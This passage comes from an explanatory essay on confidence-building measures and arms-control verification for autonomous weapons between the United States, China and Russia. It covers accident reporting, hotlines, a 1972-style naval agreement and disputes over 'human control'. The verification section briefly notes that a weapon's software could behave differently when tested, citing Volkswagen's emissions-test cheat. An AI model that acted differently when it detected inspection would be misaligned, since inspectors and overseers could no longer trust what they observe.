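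In May 2026 the two governments agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it is unclear whether it has met. Their officials held a similar meeting in Geneva in May 2024, which did not grow into a regular series. AI is also a broad subject, so the dialogue could spend all its time on commercial models and export controls without reaching weapons. Unlike the experts in the unofficial talks, though, officials could commit their governments to something.

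### Which misreading would each proposal correct?

Confidence-building measures are steps that make a state's conduct easier for others to understand. Experts often present them as a package, but each one addresses a different mistake, and some would not address the mistake a given government is making.

Exchanging testing methods is meant to reduce the peacetime error, in which a state mistakes a rival's trust in its weapon for aggression. In the earlier example, State B assumed a 30 per cent chance that State A, if content, would trust its weapon. When A fielded first, B put the chance that A was aggressive at 27 per cent. If A showed B how it tests its weapons, and B raised the 30 per cent to 60, B's estimate of the chance that A was aggressive would fall to 16 per cent.

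The exchange might also show that part of the disagreement is about definitions. Suppose A and B run the same thousand trials. If A counts a loss of control only when the operator cannot stop the weapon, as the American experts' definition suggests, and B counts every departure from what people intended, as the Chinese military lawyer Li Qiang does, B will report more failures from the same results. Two governments could discover this by exchanging their scoring rules, without sharing any code. Russia would probably refuse to share even its scoring rules, since it has called reliability too subjective for international discussion.

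Regular reporting of accidents would make it easier for a victim in a crisis to believe that a weapon had malfunctioned, because a state that has heard about a rival's failures for years has a better idea of how common they are. In the earlier calculation, after hearing an apology, a victim who thought malfunctions five times as common put the chance of a deliberate attack at 17 per cent instead of 50. But governments dislike publicising their failures, and a cynical one might report invented ones to prepare an excuse.

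Better evidence after an incident could have the same effect as a better record before it. A state could regularly send its rival a digital fingerprint of its boats' records, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anybody edits the file but reveals nothing about its contents. If a boat then killed somebody, its owner could hand over the relevant file, and the rival could check that nobody had altered it since the fingerprint was sent. Suppose this cut the chance that an attacker would successfully claim a malfunction from one in two to one in ten. Even a victim who thinks malfunctions are rare would then put the chance of a deliberate attack at 17 per cent instead of 50. The fingerprint cannot prove that the original record was true or complete, and a boat that sinks before transmitting leaves no record to check.

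Hotlines would let a government explain itself in the first hours, before either side has retaliated. But a call doesn't make the explanation more believable, the caller may not know what went wrong, and a hotline is useless if nobody answers, as American officials found during the balloon incident. Two governments could make a hotline more useful by agreeing in advance what happens after a call. For example, both sides could pull their uncrewed vessels back a set distance while engineers look at the records. Keeping to the arrangement would make a state's apology more believable.

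Giving notice of exercises helps prevent a simpler mistake, that of seeing a hundred drones take off and assuming an attack has begun. The United States and China have had a voluntary arrangement to notify each other of major military activities since 2014, and they could extend it to large drone exercises. Knowing the dates and places would not tell the other side how much the drones do on their own. A ship's crew could in principle also announce by radio when they switch its guns to automatic fire, so that others keep away. But a captain would be reluctant to do this in a crisis, because the enemy would also learn when the guns were not on automatic.

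### A naval agreement as a model

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea may be the most promising model. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had spent years shadowing, buzzing and sometimes hitting one another. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, use common signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships, and it needed no inspectors because a captain could see when somebody broke the rules.

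Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous weapons in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Uncrewed boats might have to carry distinctive lights, stay a minimum distance from crewed warships and turn away when they receive a standard radio call. Such rules could prevent some clashes between automated systems, and would settle what an uncrewed boat should do in an encounter, which existing rules leave unclear.

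The two sides could also accept the distance rule without agreeing on how dangerous the weapons are. State A might accept it because it would give up little, and State B because it fears an accident. After a collision, they could argue about whether a boat came too close instead of guessing what its owner intended.

The agreement would have weaknesses. If every boat must turn away from a warship, an enemy can herd the boats out of a strait by sailing at them. Software follows a distance rule only when its sensors measure the distance correctly, which they may not do during a malfunction. Finally, the 1972 agreement worked because both navies wanted fewer accidents, but Chinese commanders may see some value in making other navies nervous in waters that China claims. If so, better rules would not remove the problem.

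### Why is compliance so hard to check?

Verifying a ban or a numerical limit would take more than observation from a ship's bridge. Inspectors would face both halves of Colin Kahl's "double-distinguishability problem". They would have to tell military software from civilian software, and autonomous weapons from other weapons. A program that recognises lorries may manage traffic or choose targets, and a data centre looks much the same whichever kind of program it is training. Two drones may have the same wings, camera and warhead, even if only one can pick its own target.

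Limits on nuclear missiles were easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons would be. A missile silo has no civilian use and a satellite can photograph it, so the superpowers could count each other's silos without going inside. An inspector would have to examine a drone's software to establish that the drone cannot choose its own targets. The same examination could show what the drone's camera fails to recognise, how it responds to jamming and which decoys would fool it. A rival could use that knowledge to defeat every drone of the type. An inspection thorough enough to be convincing may therefore reveal too much for a state to accept.

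Inspectors could protect more secrets by watching a demonstration instead of reading the code, but a program can behave differently under test. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Even an honest inspection would quickly go out of date, since the owner could load new software soon afterwards.

Some physical features are easier to check. An inspector could confirm that a drone has a working radio link, a small warhead or a battery that limits its range. None of these shows that a person approves the attack, but removing the link, as Russia did with the V2U, makes approval impossible. Governments could also agree to keep certain drones out of an area and use radar to detect violations. These measures limit the damage an uncontrolled weapon can do without settling whether it is autonomous. They would work best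 between states that mainly fear each other, because each would want the other to see that it was complying.

### Do the same words mean the same thing?

American, Chinese and Russian officials all say that people should remain responsible for the use of force, and in September 2026 they accepted the same working definition of the weapons they are discussing. The definition is real but limited progress, because governments can still disagree about how dangerous those weapons are.

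The phrase "human control" conceals more disagreement. China's diplomats take it to mean that people can suspend a weapon at any time. Russia's papers allow control through limits that an official sets before launch. The Pentagon avoids the term and refers instead to "appropriate" human judgment. All three could agree to a text requiring human control without changing their weapons.

Diplomats often choose vague wording deliberately and for good reasons. It kept the United States and Russia in the Geneva process, and critics at home and abroad can hold a government to an agreed phrase. But vague wording can also create distrust later. Suppose states A and B both promise human control, but A means an off switch and B means human approval of every strike. When A fields a boat that selects its own targets, B will see a broken promise as well as a dangerous weapon, and so will have one more reason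 to think A dishonest.

The experts who meet over the next two years could test the wording on real weapons: the original Harpy, a Patriot battery in automatic mode, a Ukrainian drone whose pilot has lost the link, and a V2U with no modem. Each delegation would say whether people control the weapon and what single change would alter its answer. Governments would be reluctant to discuss weapons they own, so the experts might have to use invented ones with the same features. If the delegations gave similar answers, their shared wording would reflect a shared view of control. Otherwise, they would at least learn what each of them means by the wording before anyone fields another weapon.
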